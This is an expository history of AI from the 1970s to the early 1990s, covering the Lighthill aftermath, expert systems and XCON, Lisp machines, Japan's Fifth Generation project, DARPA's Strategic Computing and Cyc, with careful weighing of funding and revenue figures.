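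AI research continued in Britain after the Lighthill report. The areas Lighthill had approved of, automation and brain modeling, remained respectable, and researchers could work under those names. At Edinburgh, Longuet-Higgins had laid foundations for later departments of cognitive science there and at Sussex. Bernard Meltzer's department had begun work that grew into logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer draws the conclusions. The main losses were robotics and, for almost a decade, any large program for AI as a single field. The next attempt came in 1982 and led to the AI part of the Alvey program.

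That year Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reviewed British AI for the council and recommended significantly upgrading staff and facilities at Edinburgh. Lighthill wrote to the council to defend his record. Agar quotes him as saying that the changes after his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish", while Michie moved to the sidelines and then took early retirement. Lighthill was writing ten years after the event, so his letter does not prove what Flowers intended in 1971. It does fit Haigh's account, because Lighthill counted Michie's removal from a central role as one of the report's benefits.

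### Haigh's case against a first winter

Haigh doubts that Lighthill's report caused an international collapse. The dates also fit poorly with the standard story that the report made American funders ask harder questions. Congress had passed the Mansfield Amendment more than two years before Lighthill finished his survey, and DARPA's speech program ran until 1976.

In the Communications of the ACM column, Haigh also questions whether there was a general collapse. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computing, had a special interest group for AI called SIGART. It had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978 it had 3,500, although histories usually treat those five years as the darkest of the first winter. Membership grew about 23 percent a year over that period, slightly faster than in the four years before the report.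 The growth of computing in general doesn't account for this, since the ACM's total membership grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. By 1978, one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART.

Haigh also measures how often the phrase "artificial intelligence" appears in Google's collection of scanned English books. Its use stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, supposedly a golden age, and then grew steadily from 1970 to 1980. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977. In 1979 researchers founded an American AI association.

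He suggests that the memory of a winter comes from a small group, the researchers and graduates of the few laboratories with large DARPA contracts, who later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. According to Haigh's lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, seven AI textbooks appeared between 1971 and 1977, and all eight of their authors had degrees from MIT or Stanford. If those laboratories had a bad decade, the textbooks and memoirs would describe it as a bad decade for AI as a whole.

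This is good evidence that interest in AI grew, but it does not measure funding. Joining SIGART cost little and did not require a research post. If total funding had stayed flat while membership rose from 1,241 to 3,500, the money per member would have fallen by almost two-thirds. The leading laboratories might also have lost grants while students and programmers elsewhere were joining. Haigh gives no funding series and calls his figures a first step. The count of printed phrases is weaker evidence, because a book attacking AI adds to it as much as a book promoting it, and several attacks appeared in these years. Neither measure is specific to Britain, so neither shows that British researchers were exaggerating their losses.

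Still, the 1970s were not a winter for the field as a whole, because interest in AI rose even though funding fell in some places, including Edinburgh.

### How much weight the episode can carry

Britain was a small part of the field. Michie estimated in 1973 that the American effort was at least twenty times the size of the British one. Britain had only two main research groups, at Edinburgh and Sussex, and the loss of one group's robotics project probably had little effect on worldwide progress. Michie disagrees to some extent, since he thought Britain had a substantial share of the best work in 1973, but his view is hard to reconcile with Sutherland's estimate of a seven-year lag.

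The evidence on the no-control claim is mixed. One council chairman and one adviser were enough to stop a line of research across a whole country, against the advice of the council's own committee. They could do this because British AI depended on very few sources of money. But many of the researchers continued their careers abroad, so the decision moved some of the work instead of ending it. Flowers's council did not want to prevent AI, but a government that did would have had the same difficulty.

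The episode also affects how many times critics can say that AI has collapsed. Their argument depends on two failures of roughly the same kind. The British cut was real but local, and the field was growing elsewhere at the time. Haigh does accept that a real winter began in the late 1980s, after companies had invested far more in AI than Michie's laboratory ever received.

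## Expert systems and the Lisp machine market, 1980–1990

In the 1980s, companies invested in AI mainly through expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge written as if–then rules. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford had been developing them since the late 1960s, starting with DENDRAL, the chemistry program that Lighthill counted among AI's few successes. Lighthill had complained that people had to supply the knowledge in such programs. Feigenbaum agreed that they did, and he co-founded three companies to sell expert systems.

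### How an expert system works

The two main parts of an expert system are a knowledge base, which is a collection of rules about the subject, and an inference engine, a general program that works out which rules apply to the case at hand. MYCIN, a Stanford system for diagnosing blood infections, worked backward from a possible diagnosis. It found the rules that could support the diagnosis, checked their conditions and prompted the doctor for any missing facts. Other systems work forward from the facts, applying rules whose conditions hold until they reach an answer. Both kinds can list the rules they used, so a specialist can check the reasoning.

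Keeping knowledge separate from the program that uses it allows a system to use that knowledge in more ways. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) give the example of payroll software in *Expert Systems*. An ordinary payroll program contains plenty of knowledge about tax, but it can use it only in ways its programmers fixed in advance. A knowledge-based version could also answer hypothetical questions, such as how much tax an employee would save with two more deductions.

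Medical rules are rarely certain, so MYCIN attached a number called a certainty factor to each conclusion. A factor of 1 meant that the conclusion was definitely true, and 0 meant that there was no evidence either way. Suppose one rule supports a particular bacterium with a factor of 0.6 and another supports it with 0.5. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.4 below certainty, and the second closes half of that gap:

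0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8

A third rule with a factor of 0.5 would raise the total to 0.9. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total never exceeds 1. But the formula treats each rule as separate evidence, so if two rules rely on the same laboratory test, the program counts that test twice and the total is too high. The factors were also doctors' estimates rather than measured frequencies.

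Few experts could write down the rules they used. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* describes how "knowledge engineers" interviewed the expert, drafted rules and ran them on test cases. When the system got a case wrong, the engineers traced the chain of rules that had led to the mistake and asked the expert what to change. Feigenbaum's group also took the medical rules out of MYCIN and kept the inference engine as a "shell" that engineers could fill with rules on another subject. Feigenbaum claimed that a system with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a highly skilled professional.

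### XCON

XCON, a system at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, did the most to persuade companies of the value of expert systems. Customers ordered Digital's VAX computers as a list of parts, and some orders left out essential parts or combined incompatible ones. Technical staff had to check the orders, which caused delays, and Digital had tried and failed to write a conventional program for the job. In December 1978 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University proposed an expert system. Digital was not convinced enough to pay for one, so he and a colleague offered to build a prototype within a few months.

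XCON worked forward from the customer's order until it had a complete specification for the computer. Its first version had 480 rules. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. Digital claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

Writers often repeat that figure, but it is uncertain. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* and the Middlesex University notes both put XCON's savings at $25 million a year, while some popular accounts give $40 million as the total over six years. The two annual figures may be consistent, because the larger one covers a second system. But both probably come from Digital, which had an interest in reporting large savings because it sold computers to companies that wanted their own expert systems.

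XCON was also expensive to maintain. It grew to about 2,500 rules, several times as many as Feigenbaum thought a system needed. By 1989, Digital had assigned 59 technical staff to maintain its internal expert systems, according to Haigh, who takes the number from *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, an article by members of the company's team. Even if each cost $150,000 a year, the total would have been about $9 million, well below either estimate of the savings. XCON was therefore probably a good investment for Digital. But Digital had thousands of orders a year to check, and a company with fewer decisions to automate would have paid similar salaries for much smaller savings.

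*Time* reported that for several years XCON was the only expert system in commercial use by which companies could judge the technology. There were rumors of bigger successes. Software Memories' *AI memories* describes a 1984 conference at which a man from United Airlines said that a flight-pricing system was earning the airline more than $100 million a year. The blogger assumed that he had misspoken, and United did not let anyone discuss the subject publicly again for a long time. Meanwhile, Teknowledge, an expert-system company, was demonstrating its product with a program that used about 40 rules to choose a wine.

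### Lisp machines

Many expert systems ran in Lisp, the main programming language of AI research. Lisp represents both data and programs as lists that can grow and shrink while a program runs. This suits problems whose data cannot be specified in advance, but it overloaded the ordinary computers of the 1970s. *Symbolics, Inc*, by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, explains that each element of a list needs two memory addresses, one for the element and one for the rest of the list. The PDP-10, the processor in the DEC System 10 that Edinburgh had wanted, packed both into one 36-bit word, which left 18 bits for each. A program could therefore reach only 2¹⁸, or 262,144, locations, too few for a large expert system. Users also had to share the machine's computing power.

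At MIT, Thomas Knight, Richard Greenblatt and Jack Holloway built a single-user computer with a processor designed for Lisp. In the later commercial machines, each 32-bit piece of data included a 4-bit tag identifying its type, such as a number or a list. The hardware checked the tags as the program ran, so programmers did not have to declare types in advance and found errors sooner. Special instructions also helped with garbage collection, which recycles memory that a program no longer needs. A short program to calculate factorials took 160 bits on the MIT machine and 576 bits on the PDP-10.

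Symbolics, founded in 1980, and Lisp Machines Inc. grew out of this work. Xerox and Texas Instruments also sold Lisp machines, but Symbolics led the market. Russell Noftsker, its first chief executive, claimed that programmers were ten times as productive on its machines as on the alternatives. Symbolics machines cost perhaps five times as much as a Digital computer. Symbolics (1986) told the press that it expected more than $100 million in revenue that fiscal year, and it reached that target, according to figures from Graylin and colleagues.

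| Fiscal year | Products ($ million) | Services ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 101.6 | 12.6 | 114.2 |
| 1987 | 82.1 | 21.6 | 103.7 |
| 1988 | 55.6 | 25.5 | 81.1 |

Product sales fell by 45 percent in two years. Before the decline began, the Los Angeles Times (May 1986) reported that Digital and other large companies were building competing workstations that were less powerful than a Symbolics machine but could run Lisp. Manufacturers sold far more general-purpose microprocessors than Lisp processors and could spend more on improving them. According to the Computer History Wiki, general-purpose microprocessors eventually became so fast that Lisp machines could not keep up, even with their special hardware.

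Software companies soon gave customers another reason not to buy a Lisp machine. Tech Monitor reported that Carnegie Group, which McDermott had founded, and other AI companies were rewriting their tools in the programming language C to run on ordinary computers. Symbolics was then laying off 160 people, or 17 percent of its staff, after losing $18.1 million in one quarter. In January 1988, the company planned to lay off about a tenth of its remaining 730 employees, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988).

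Symbolics returned to profit in the quarter ending October 2, 1988, earning $415,000 on revenue of $16.3 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Symbolics Posts Profit for 1st Time in 2 Years* described revenue as flat, but the newspaper had earlier reported revenue of $24 million for the same quarter of 1987. If the earlier figure is right, sales had fallen by about a third and the profit came entirely from cutting costs.

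Graylin and colleagues blame Symbolics's management more than its competitors. The company spent twice the industry average on research, built its own monitors and wrote its own operating system. Many customers wanted only the software, which was excellent, but could not buy it without the machine. Symbolics did not switch completely to selling software until 1993. Graylin and colleagues also link part of the fall in sales to the end of "Star Wars", the American missile defense program, which had paid for many expert systems on Symbolics machines. That program ran until 1993, so any effect must have come from a change in its spending.

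The other manufacturers also struggled, though their sales are harder to track. Texas Instruments combined its AI business with industrial automation in its financial reports. Tech Monitor's *Texas Instruments 1987 Net Sales Declined Moderately* reported that the combined business lost money in 1987, partly because a major customer had gone bankrupt. That customer was presumably Lisp Machines Inc.

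### How large the industry was

Popular histories describe AI in the mid-1980s as a billion-dollar industry, and some add that a Lisp machine business worth half a billion dollars disappeared in 1987. Neither figure can be traced to company accounts. Symbolics, the market leader, had total revenue of $114 million in its best year for product sales. If Lisp Machines Inc., Texas Instruments and Xerox had each sold as much, the four companies would have reached about $457 million, still short of half a billion. The billion dollars apparently consists mostly of what companies spent on their own AI departments, rather than revenue. That total could be right, but nobody can check it.

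Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), an issue of a trade newsletter edited by Paul Harmon, gives a better estimate for software, covering what American vendors earned from tools for building expert systems.

| Source of income | 1988 ($ million) | 1989 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Small tools for personal computers | 11.0 | 6.5 |
| Mid-sized tools | 22.5 | 23.5 |
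| Mainframe tools | 11.0 | 22.0 |
| Tools written in Lisp | 20.0 | 22.5 |
| Tools for one kind of problem | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Consulting by the same vendors | 20.3 | 24.2 |
| Total | 87.8 | 104.7 |

These numbers are rough. Harmon called his method "less than scientific" and said his earlier estimates had usually been a little high. His text also gives about $30 million for mid-sized tools in 1989, which would raise that year's total to about $113 million. The research firm Ovum estimated about twice as much, perhaps because it ignored discounts. Even then, tools and the vendors' consulting would have come to about $210 million, a fifth of the often-cited $1 billion. The table leaves out hardware and more than $20 million of work by general consulting firms.

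Sales were growing, but more slowly than vendors had hoped. The newsletter had predicted 1989 sales of 7,000 mid-sized tools and 400 mainframe tools, but vendors sold about 4,500 and 237. Many small vendors had closed. Users were doing better, with several hundred substantial systems in use and several thousand smaller ones for jobs such as troubleshooting equipment. Harmon concluded that "the AI winter is over" and that vendors with successful products would soon prosper, but expert systems went out of fashion soon afterward.

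### The 1984 warning

The "AI winter" that Harmon declared over had been discussed since at least 1984, when the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel on "The Dark Ages of AI" at its annual meeting. The transcript that Drew McDermott of Yale and colleagues published shows that he warned of such a winter when he introduced the panel. He said that "some" people already called his worst case the AI winter, so he did not claim to have coined the term. Some secondary accounts credit the warning to Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky, and others to Schank and John McDermott. Minsky was not on the panel, and John McDermott, the designer of XCON, was on it but argued against the warning. The shared surname probably explains some of the confusion.

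Drew McDermott asked the audience to imagine the field five years later. He did not think his scenario, or even a milder version of it, was likely.

| Worst case for 1989 | What had happened by about 1990 |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon's Strategic Computing program collapses because its autonomous vehicles fail | DARPA had dropped its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987, but the program's speech recognition work had gone well |
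| Japan's Fifth Generation project leads nowhere and the government leaves computing | The project was still running |
| Every startup fails | Lisp Machines Inc. and many small vendors had failed, but Symbolics and several software companies were still trading |
| Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and the other large companies lose interest | Texas Instruments was keeping a low profile in Lisp machines, while IBM and Digital were becoming more active in expert systems |
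| Nobody can get money for AI, and researchers rename their projects | DARPA had cut back, and vendors were replacing "expert systems" with "knowledge-based systems" |

McDermott had correctly identified most of the places where trouble would start. Haigh writes that by the end of the decade events were unfolding just as McDermott had described, but that is too strong for 1990, because large companies were still investing and income from software tools was still rising.

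The other panelists disagreed about what effect disappointment would have. John McDermott thought that customers who had expected too much would become better informed and keep paying, as long as some systems were useful. When an audience member asked for examples of successful systems other than XCON, McDermott named several but admitted he did not know how much money they saved. Ron Ohlander, who managed AI funding at DARPA, predicted a shakeout among machine makers and expert-system companies, but he expected the successes to sustain government funding. He also said there was no chance of another cut like the one that ended the speech program, which he had heard DARPA dropped in favor of newer projects.

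Schank, also of Yale, worried that large companies were setting up AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject. He expected their executives to complain to the Secretary of Defense when those groups disappointed them. He described a real estate developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-system companies. The developer thought such systems already contained everything an expert knew, and Schank had to tell him that nobody knew how to do that. Schank feared even more that researchers would abandon science for product development. A DARPA official had told him that the agency had more research money than researchers to spend it on.

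John McDermott and Ohlander were each partly right. Companies that used expert systems became more confident, as McDermott expected. The shakeout that Ohlander expected also came. Ohlander had expected interest in applications to outlast it, and among the companies using expert systems it did.

### Why databases survived

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which hold a company's records in linked tables and let users search them in many ways. Companies began selling both at about the same time. Both started as ideas that many people thought impractical and had impressive prototypes, and work on both won Turing awards, the highest prize in computing. IBM and the University of California, Berkeley, did the crucial early work on relational databases, and startups turned that work into products. One of them, Oracle, is now among the world's most successful companies.

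His explanation is that most companies could not develop the skills that expert systems required. They had bought software to replace scarce experts and then had to hire AI specialists to maintain it, and a shortage of those specialists had pushed up their wages.

This difference depends largely on where the content comes from. Every company's staff already record customers, orders and employees as part of their normal work, so the same database program can serve a bank or an airline. An expert-system shell comes without rules, and knowledge engineers have to get them for each task from busy specialists and revise them whenever products or regulations change. A database also offers some of the flexibility that Bobrow and colleagues valued, because users can ask questions that its designers did not anticipate.

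Lisp machines made matters worse by separating expert systems from the data they needed. Companies kept their records on mainframes and other ordinary computers, and Noftsker acknowledged that a well-written database would run faster on a Digital VAX than on a Symbolics machine. Cutter Information Corp. found that the strongest vendors in 1989 were those that offered the same tool for mainframes and smaller computers, but by then it was too late for most of the others. Some of the technology survived in the rule engines that Oracle and other business software companies later built into their products.

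Haigh chose these two technologies knowing which one had succeeded, so the comparison cannot prove a general rule. It does show that products with similar origins and prestige can fare very differently, depending on how much work they leave to the customer.

### What the revenue protected

Companies kept using AI where it paid for itself. Digital kept a large staff working on its expert systems because the systems saved more than they cost. Lisp outlived the Lisp machine because the software company Lucid sold versions of it for computers made by IBM, Sun and others.

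Symbolics went from its best year for revenue to mass layoffs within months. Many of its customers were still using AI but had found a cheaper way to run the same kind of program.

Much of the income also came from people who were trying out the technology rather than relying on it. Symbolics designed its machines for developers, many of whom worked on military projects. The best-selling small tool, VP-Expert, had sold about 60,000 copies at $249 or less, and Cutter Information Corp. attributed most sales of small tools to schools and to individuals who wanted to experiment. These customers buy a product because they expect it to become useful, and they are likely to stop buying when the grant runs out or the experiment ends. A vendor's accounts do not separate sales to them from sales to a customer like Digital.

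Ohlander had hoped that commercial success would sustain public funding for research, but DARPA cut back its AI program while Digital was still reporting large savings from XCON. Those savings were good evidence that rules could configure computers but gave DARPA no reason to think that rules could drive a vehicle. They were equally weak evidence for the near-term claim, since a company can profit from a method for years without bringing it closer to general intelligence.

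## National AI programs in Japan, the United States and Britain, 1982–1993

While companies were buying expert systems, governments started their own AI programs. Japan announced its program in 1981 and began work in 1982. The United States, Britain and the European Community followed within about two years, largely because they feared losing the computer industry to Japan. The 1980s are therefore a test of an argument behind the no-control claim, that no country can stop working on AI while its rivals continue.

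### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Engineers used to divide computers into four generations by their components, first vacuum tubes, then transistors, integrated circuits and very dense chips. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) wanted a fifth generation that would also work differently, drawing conclusions from stored knowledge with about a thousand processors running at the same time.

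According to Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's researchers, a committee planned the Fifth Generation project in well over a hundred meetings from 1979 to 1981 (Kahaner 1993, *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*). Japanese computers had caught up with foreign ones, and officials wanted the country to contribute original science. Ehud Shapiro, an Israeli computer scientist who visited in 1982, wrote at the time that the project would refute accusations that Japan only exploited other countries' knowledge (quoted in his later evaluation of the project, Shapiro 1992). MITI therefore invited foreign researchers to take part and published its results, which a government trying to win a race would be unlikely to do.

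In 1982 MITI and the computer makers set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo. Its research director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, borrowed about 40 engineers, all under 35, from the leading companies for three years each. By fiscal 1991 ICOT had 90 staff, and companies under contract had another 500 people working on the project (Uchida, 1994, *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project*).

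Accounts of the cost of Japan's Fifth Generation project differ widely. Kahaner and the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* put it at about 54 billion yen over eleven years. Some accounts give almost 57 billion, which is roughly the total if it includes the 2.6 billion yen that MITI budgeted for two follow-on years. Popular claims that Japan set aside "billions" are correct only in yen. The dollar figures vary more because the yen roughly doubled in value during the project. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, converts 54.15 billion yen to $416.54 million, but at the 1982 exchange rate the same sum was worth only about $220 million.

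The project was also small compared with the industry it was supposed to transform. Its budget peaked at 7.2 billion yen in fiscal 1991. Japanese makers of electronics and communications equipment spent about 2,150 billion yen on research and development in 1990, roughly 300 times as much.

### The bet on logic programming

ICOT based the whole project on logic programming, which Alain Colmerauer in Marseille and Robert Kowalski in London had developed in the 1970s. The computer answers a question by proving the answer from the programmer's facts and rules, such as these in Prolog, the best-known logic language:

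```
parent(ann, bob).
parent(ann, beth).
parent(beth, carl).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first three lines record that Ann is a parent of Bob and Beth, and that Beth is a parent of Carl. The last line is a rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some person Y and Y is a parent of Z. To find Ann's grandchildren, a user types `grandparent(ann, Z)`. Prolog first finds Ann's child Bob, but no fact lists Bob as a parent, so it goes back, tries Beth and finds Carl. The programmer did not have to write instructions for this search, and the same four lines can also answer the reverse question of who Carl's grandparents are.

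Each successful match with a fact or rule counts as one logical inference, so the question about Ann takes four inferences. Engineers measured the speed of these machines in logical inferences per second (LIPS). A typical workstation of the early 1980s ran at about 100,000 LIPS. ICOT's planners wanted 100 million to 1 billion, at least a thousand times as many.

Kowalski (1982), in *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation*, argued that logic programming was useful for databases and software specification as well as AI, and that it suited machines with many processors. For example, one processor could check whether Bob had children while another checked whether Beth did. The Fifth Generation plan therefore needed a single language that could express knowledge and divide work among a thousand processors.

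Prolog tries possibilities in a fixed order, and Furukawa called its lack of concurrency a serious problem. Shapiro, as well as Keith Clark and Steve Gregory in London, developed experimental languages that addressed it. Kazunori Ueda of ICOT simplified these into a language of his own, and ICOT based its main programming language, KL1, on his design.

In these languages, a program commits to a rule as soon as that rule's opening conditions hold, and discards the alternatives. This makes parallel work much easier to organize, because no processor has to undo a step that others are relying on. But a program that had committed to Bob would not go back and try Beth. Programmers who wanted to explore every possibility had to write the search themselves, so ICOT gave up some of what had made logic programming attractive for AI.

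### The machines and their speed

ICOT first built a single-processor workstation for logic programming, the PSI, and then connected PSI processors into a prototype parallel machine. According to *Multi-PSI*, it had to design only the network controller from scratch. In October 1989, when ICOT had a 64-processor parallel machine, the Los Angeles Times (1989) quoted a critic who called this "quite a step down" from the promised 1,000. The critic was probably judging the interim prototype rather than the final machine. An American researcher told the same newspaper that the Japanese had pioneered some aspects of the technology.

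ICOT then developed five models of its final design, the parallel inference machine. The largest, PIM/p, had up to 512 processors. *Outline of 5 modules of PIM* describes how ICOT grouped these processors in clusters of eight that shared a memory and connected up to 64 clusters in a network. Another model had 256 processors. When Uchida writes of machines with about 1,000 processors, he is probably counting several models together.

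Measurements of the speed differ, but they all put it near the bottom of the target range. *What is PIM?* gives about 250 million reductions per second for the full PIM/p, measured on joining two lists, a simple operation that shows a machine at its best. A reduction is one application of a KL1 rule, roughly comparable to a logical inference. Feigenbaum and Shrobe (1993) evaluated the whole project in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project*, and Feigenbaum reported a speed of 150 million logical inferences per second (LIPS). David Warren of the University of Bristol also thought that ICOT had met its target of 100 million, which he called "an outstanding accomplishment" in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*.

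### Why meeting the target was not enough

Ordinary computers had meanwhile become much faster. Warren wrote that the newest commercial processors already equaled or beat ICOT's PSI workstations at running logic programs. He thought commercial machines with several processors might come close to ICOT's largest ones if they had the same software. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, still believed that specialized hardware must have some advantage, but the advantage might disappear because general-purpose machines improved so much while engineers were building a specialized one.

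ICOT's own later results support them. In 1993 it released KLIC, a system that translated KL1 programs into C so that they could run on ordinary computers. Uchida reports that KLIC reached 3.7 million LIPS on a workstation processor from the American company Digital. A PIM processor ran at 0.3 to 0.6 million reductions per second. If the two measures are comparable, the Digital processor was as fast as 6 to 12 of ICOT's, and about 70 of the Digital processors would have matched the peak speed of the full PIM/p, at least on paper. Makers of Lisp machines had lost their market to ordinary computers a few years earlier.

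The project also lacked applications that anyone needed. ICOT's researchers wrote some impressive programs, including a theorem prover whose speed rose almost in proportion to the number of processors and which later settled some open problems in algebra. Another program predicted the possible judgments in a criminal case from the penal code and earlier cases. But Feigenbaum found that the applications were demonstrations nobody had put into regular use. He added that the computer makers had become disenchanted, partly because ICOT worked only in a programming language outside the mainstream.

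Shapiro thought the applications showed that logic programming was practical but did not conclusively show that it was superior. He blamed the artificial setting, since ICOT's staff had chosen the problems themselves, and argued that people who need an application should develop it. Warren thought ICOT had put too much effort into hardware and operating systems and too little into knowledge processing, its intended goal.

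The schedule made the Fifth Generation project's problems worse. *R&D History of the FGCS Project* describes how ICOT revised its plans after each of the three stages, with budgets that depended on results. The researchers could change direction, as they did when they replaced Prolog with KL1, but they could not drop the promised machine. According to *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, they spent most of the last four years building prototypes of technology they had already conceived. *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* contains a similar complaint, that officials had set up ten years of basic research as if it were industrial development, with fixed milestones and hardware.

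### Verdicts on the project

Most foreign specialists who evaluated Japan's Fifth Generation project for ICOT in 1992 praised it. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, wrote that foreigners usually considered the vision a success and the hardware a failure, because it could not compete commercially. Clark (1992), in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, believed ICOT's claims but said ICOT had not yet proven them to a world that was perhaps looking for an excuse to call the project a failure.

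These specialists were not neutral, since Clark, Shapiro and Warren had spent their careers on logic programming and ICOT was its largest supporter. Shapiro wrote that the "Logic Programming Mafia" had stood up one after another at the evaluation workshop to urge two MITI officials to extend ICOT's life. The next year, *The Fifth Generation Project* (Shapiro, Warren and colleagues, 1993), in Communications of the ACM, collected the personal perspectives of nine people, including Shapiro, Warren, Fuchi, Furukawa and Ueda. Criticism of the hardware and the applications carries more weight because it came from people who wanted the project to continue.

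MITI's own committee rated the research highly but thought companies could not commercialize the results within a few years because they were too far from what the market needed. MITI had already extended the project from ten years to eleven, and it paid for two more years on a much smaller scale (Uchida gives the figures).

| Fiscal year | Budget (billion yen) | Staff at ICOT | Staff at contractors |
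|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 7.2 | 90 | 500 |
| 1992 | 3.6 | 60 | 200 |
| 1993 | 1.3 | 40 | 50 |
| 1994 | 1.3 | 40 | 50 |

ICOT was due to close in March 1995. It had given its software away and let users copy and modify it freely (ICOT 1992). More than 2,100 people had downloaded files by late 1994, and dozens of universities had used KLIC to teach parallel programming. About 30 researchers from the project had moved to major universities. Japanese companies sold no fifth-generation computers, and the two largest machines went to a museum in Tokyo.

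The Fifth Generation project failed even though officials did not cancel it and it met its main numerical target, as DARPA's speech program had in 1976. In Drew McDermott's imagined worst case, the Japanese government would have left computing, but MITI went on to a new program called Real World Computing. *Beyond the Fifth Generation* (Hendler, 1994) describes the surprise of American researchers when Hiroaki Kitano, a Japanese scientist, won a major AI award in 1993 for work that included parallel computing. They had assumed that the Fifth Generation's failure meant Japan had little to offer in the subject.

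### Feigenbaum's warning and Strategic Computing

Ten years earlier, many Americans had expected Japan to succeed. Edward Feigenbaum, whose expert-system companies stood to gain if Congress funded a response, led a campaign to present the project as a major economic threat. *How the AI Boom Went Bust* quotes his call for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". He warned that without public money the United States would lose computing to Japan as it had lost television and motorcycle manufacturing.

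There was little evidence for the threat. The project cost about 8 billion yen in its first three years, roughly $11 million a year at the exchange rates of the time, and ICOT had a staff of 40 in 1983. Feigenbaum could cite a plan and a budget, but these showed only what MITI's committee believed, not whether the technology would work.

DARPA nevertheless started the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. The Defense Department spent about $1 billion on it over ten years, more than twice the cost of the Japanese project even at Ishikawa's exchange rate. By 1985 DARPA had spent $100 million on 92 projects at 60 institutions, half of them in industry. In the main history of the program, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman say that its planners envisioned a machine that could see, hear, speak and think like a human. To build it, the planners expected to integrate several lines of work. New chips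 would make faster parallel computers possible, the computers would run programs for vision, speech and reasoning, and the programs would go into military systems. DARPA promised Congress that the work would have direct military uses.

According to Haigh, the plan assumed that AI methods were ready for large-scale use and only needed better hardware. Lighthill had argued in 1972 that faster machines would not be enough. DARPA chose self-driving vehicles as a test. A vehicle had to recognize a road from camera images, plan a route and react in time, so a weakness in any of these abilities would affect its driving.

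DARPA dropped the land vehicle in 1987, the year Jack Schwartz took over the office that ran the program and cut AI research severely. Schwartz thought DARPA should fund technologies that were about to succeed, and he did not think AI was one of them. Haigh also mentions general budget cuts under President Reagan and disappointing results outside speech recognition. These explanations are compatible, since a new manager with less money would have cut the work that was behind schedule first.

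Strategic Computing continued in name until 1993, but DARPA's leaders redirected computer research to high-performance computing, or machines for very large numerical calculations. Roland and Shiman, whom Haigh quotes, write that the leaders "elected simply to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet". The $1 billion total overstates what DARPA spent on AI, because it includes chips and other hardware as well as money spent after the shift to high-performance computing.

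Some of the work lasted. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had used DARPA money to build their own self-driving vehicles, called Navlab, and later driverless vehicles drew on that research. In 1991 the military began using DART, a program from the initiative that planned the movement of troops and supplies. Supporters say that by 1995 it had saved as much as DARPA had spent on AI in thirty years. That claim is hard to check, and any savings came too late to protect the initiative, because DARPA had made its deepest cuts about four years before anyone used DART.

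### MCC and Cyc

American companies also responded to Japan by forming a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). Haigh describes it as government-sponsored, while other accounts say its member companies paid for it. MCC's most ambitious AI project was Cyc.

Doug Lenat, who led Cyc, thought that expert systems were too narrow because they lacked the everyday knowledge that people never bother to state. Someone who reads that a glass fell off a table and that Maria then fetched a broom understands that the glass broke. A computer needs rules to work this out, such as that glass is fragile, that fragile things often break when they fall on hard floors, and that people sweep up broken glass. Lenat planned to have people write down enough of this knowledge for the program to learn the rest by reading books and newspapers. He estimated that writing down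 an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years.

Haigh writes that from 1983 Lenat received 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC. Those figures do not fit Lenat's estimate that Cyc would take 2,000 person-years. Four hundred people would have done that much work in five years, yet Cyc was still far from its goal when MCC began to collapse in 1994. Over those eleven years, $500 million comes to about $45 million a year, or $114,000 a year for each of 400 people, which is plausible for an entire research consortium but far too much for one project inside it. Haigh's figures probably describe MCC as a whole, and Cyc's share is uncertain.

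In 1994 Cyc moved to a private company, which kept developing and licensing it. Cyc now holds about 30 million rules, but it never became able to teach itself everything else. Haigh suggests that a single consistent set of knowledge may have been impossible to build. People hold beliefs that conflict outside their context, for example that the dead do not walk and that Hamlet's dead father does. Because work on Cyc never stopped, a defender of symbolic AI can blame Cyc's slow progress on a shortage of money, but not on cancellation.

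### Britain and Europe

Japan invited Britain to join the Fifth Generation project. In October 1981 the Department of Industry sent a delegation of academics, officials and businesspeople to the Tokyo conference where Japan presented its plans. The British computer maker ICL was then negotiating with Fujitsu, and the delegates concluded from those talks that companies would cooperate only in narrow areas. They decided that Britain would do better to copy the Japanese approach than to join the project.

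John Alvey of British Telecom chaired the committee that planned Britain's Alvey program, which ran from 1984 to 1990. The program supported chip design, software engineering, human-computer interaction and AI, which it called "intelligent knowledge-based systems", a name without the term "artificial intelligence" that Lighthill had made unpopular. The European Community started ESPRIT, which funded joint research across national borders. The British company ICL, the French company Bull and the German company Siemens set up a shared laboratory in Munich.

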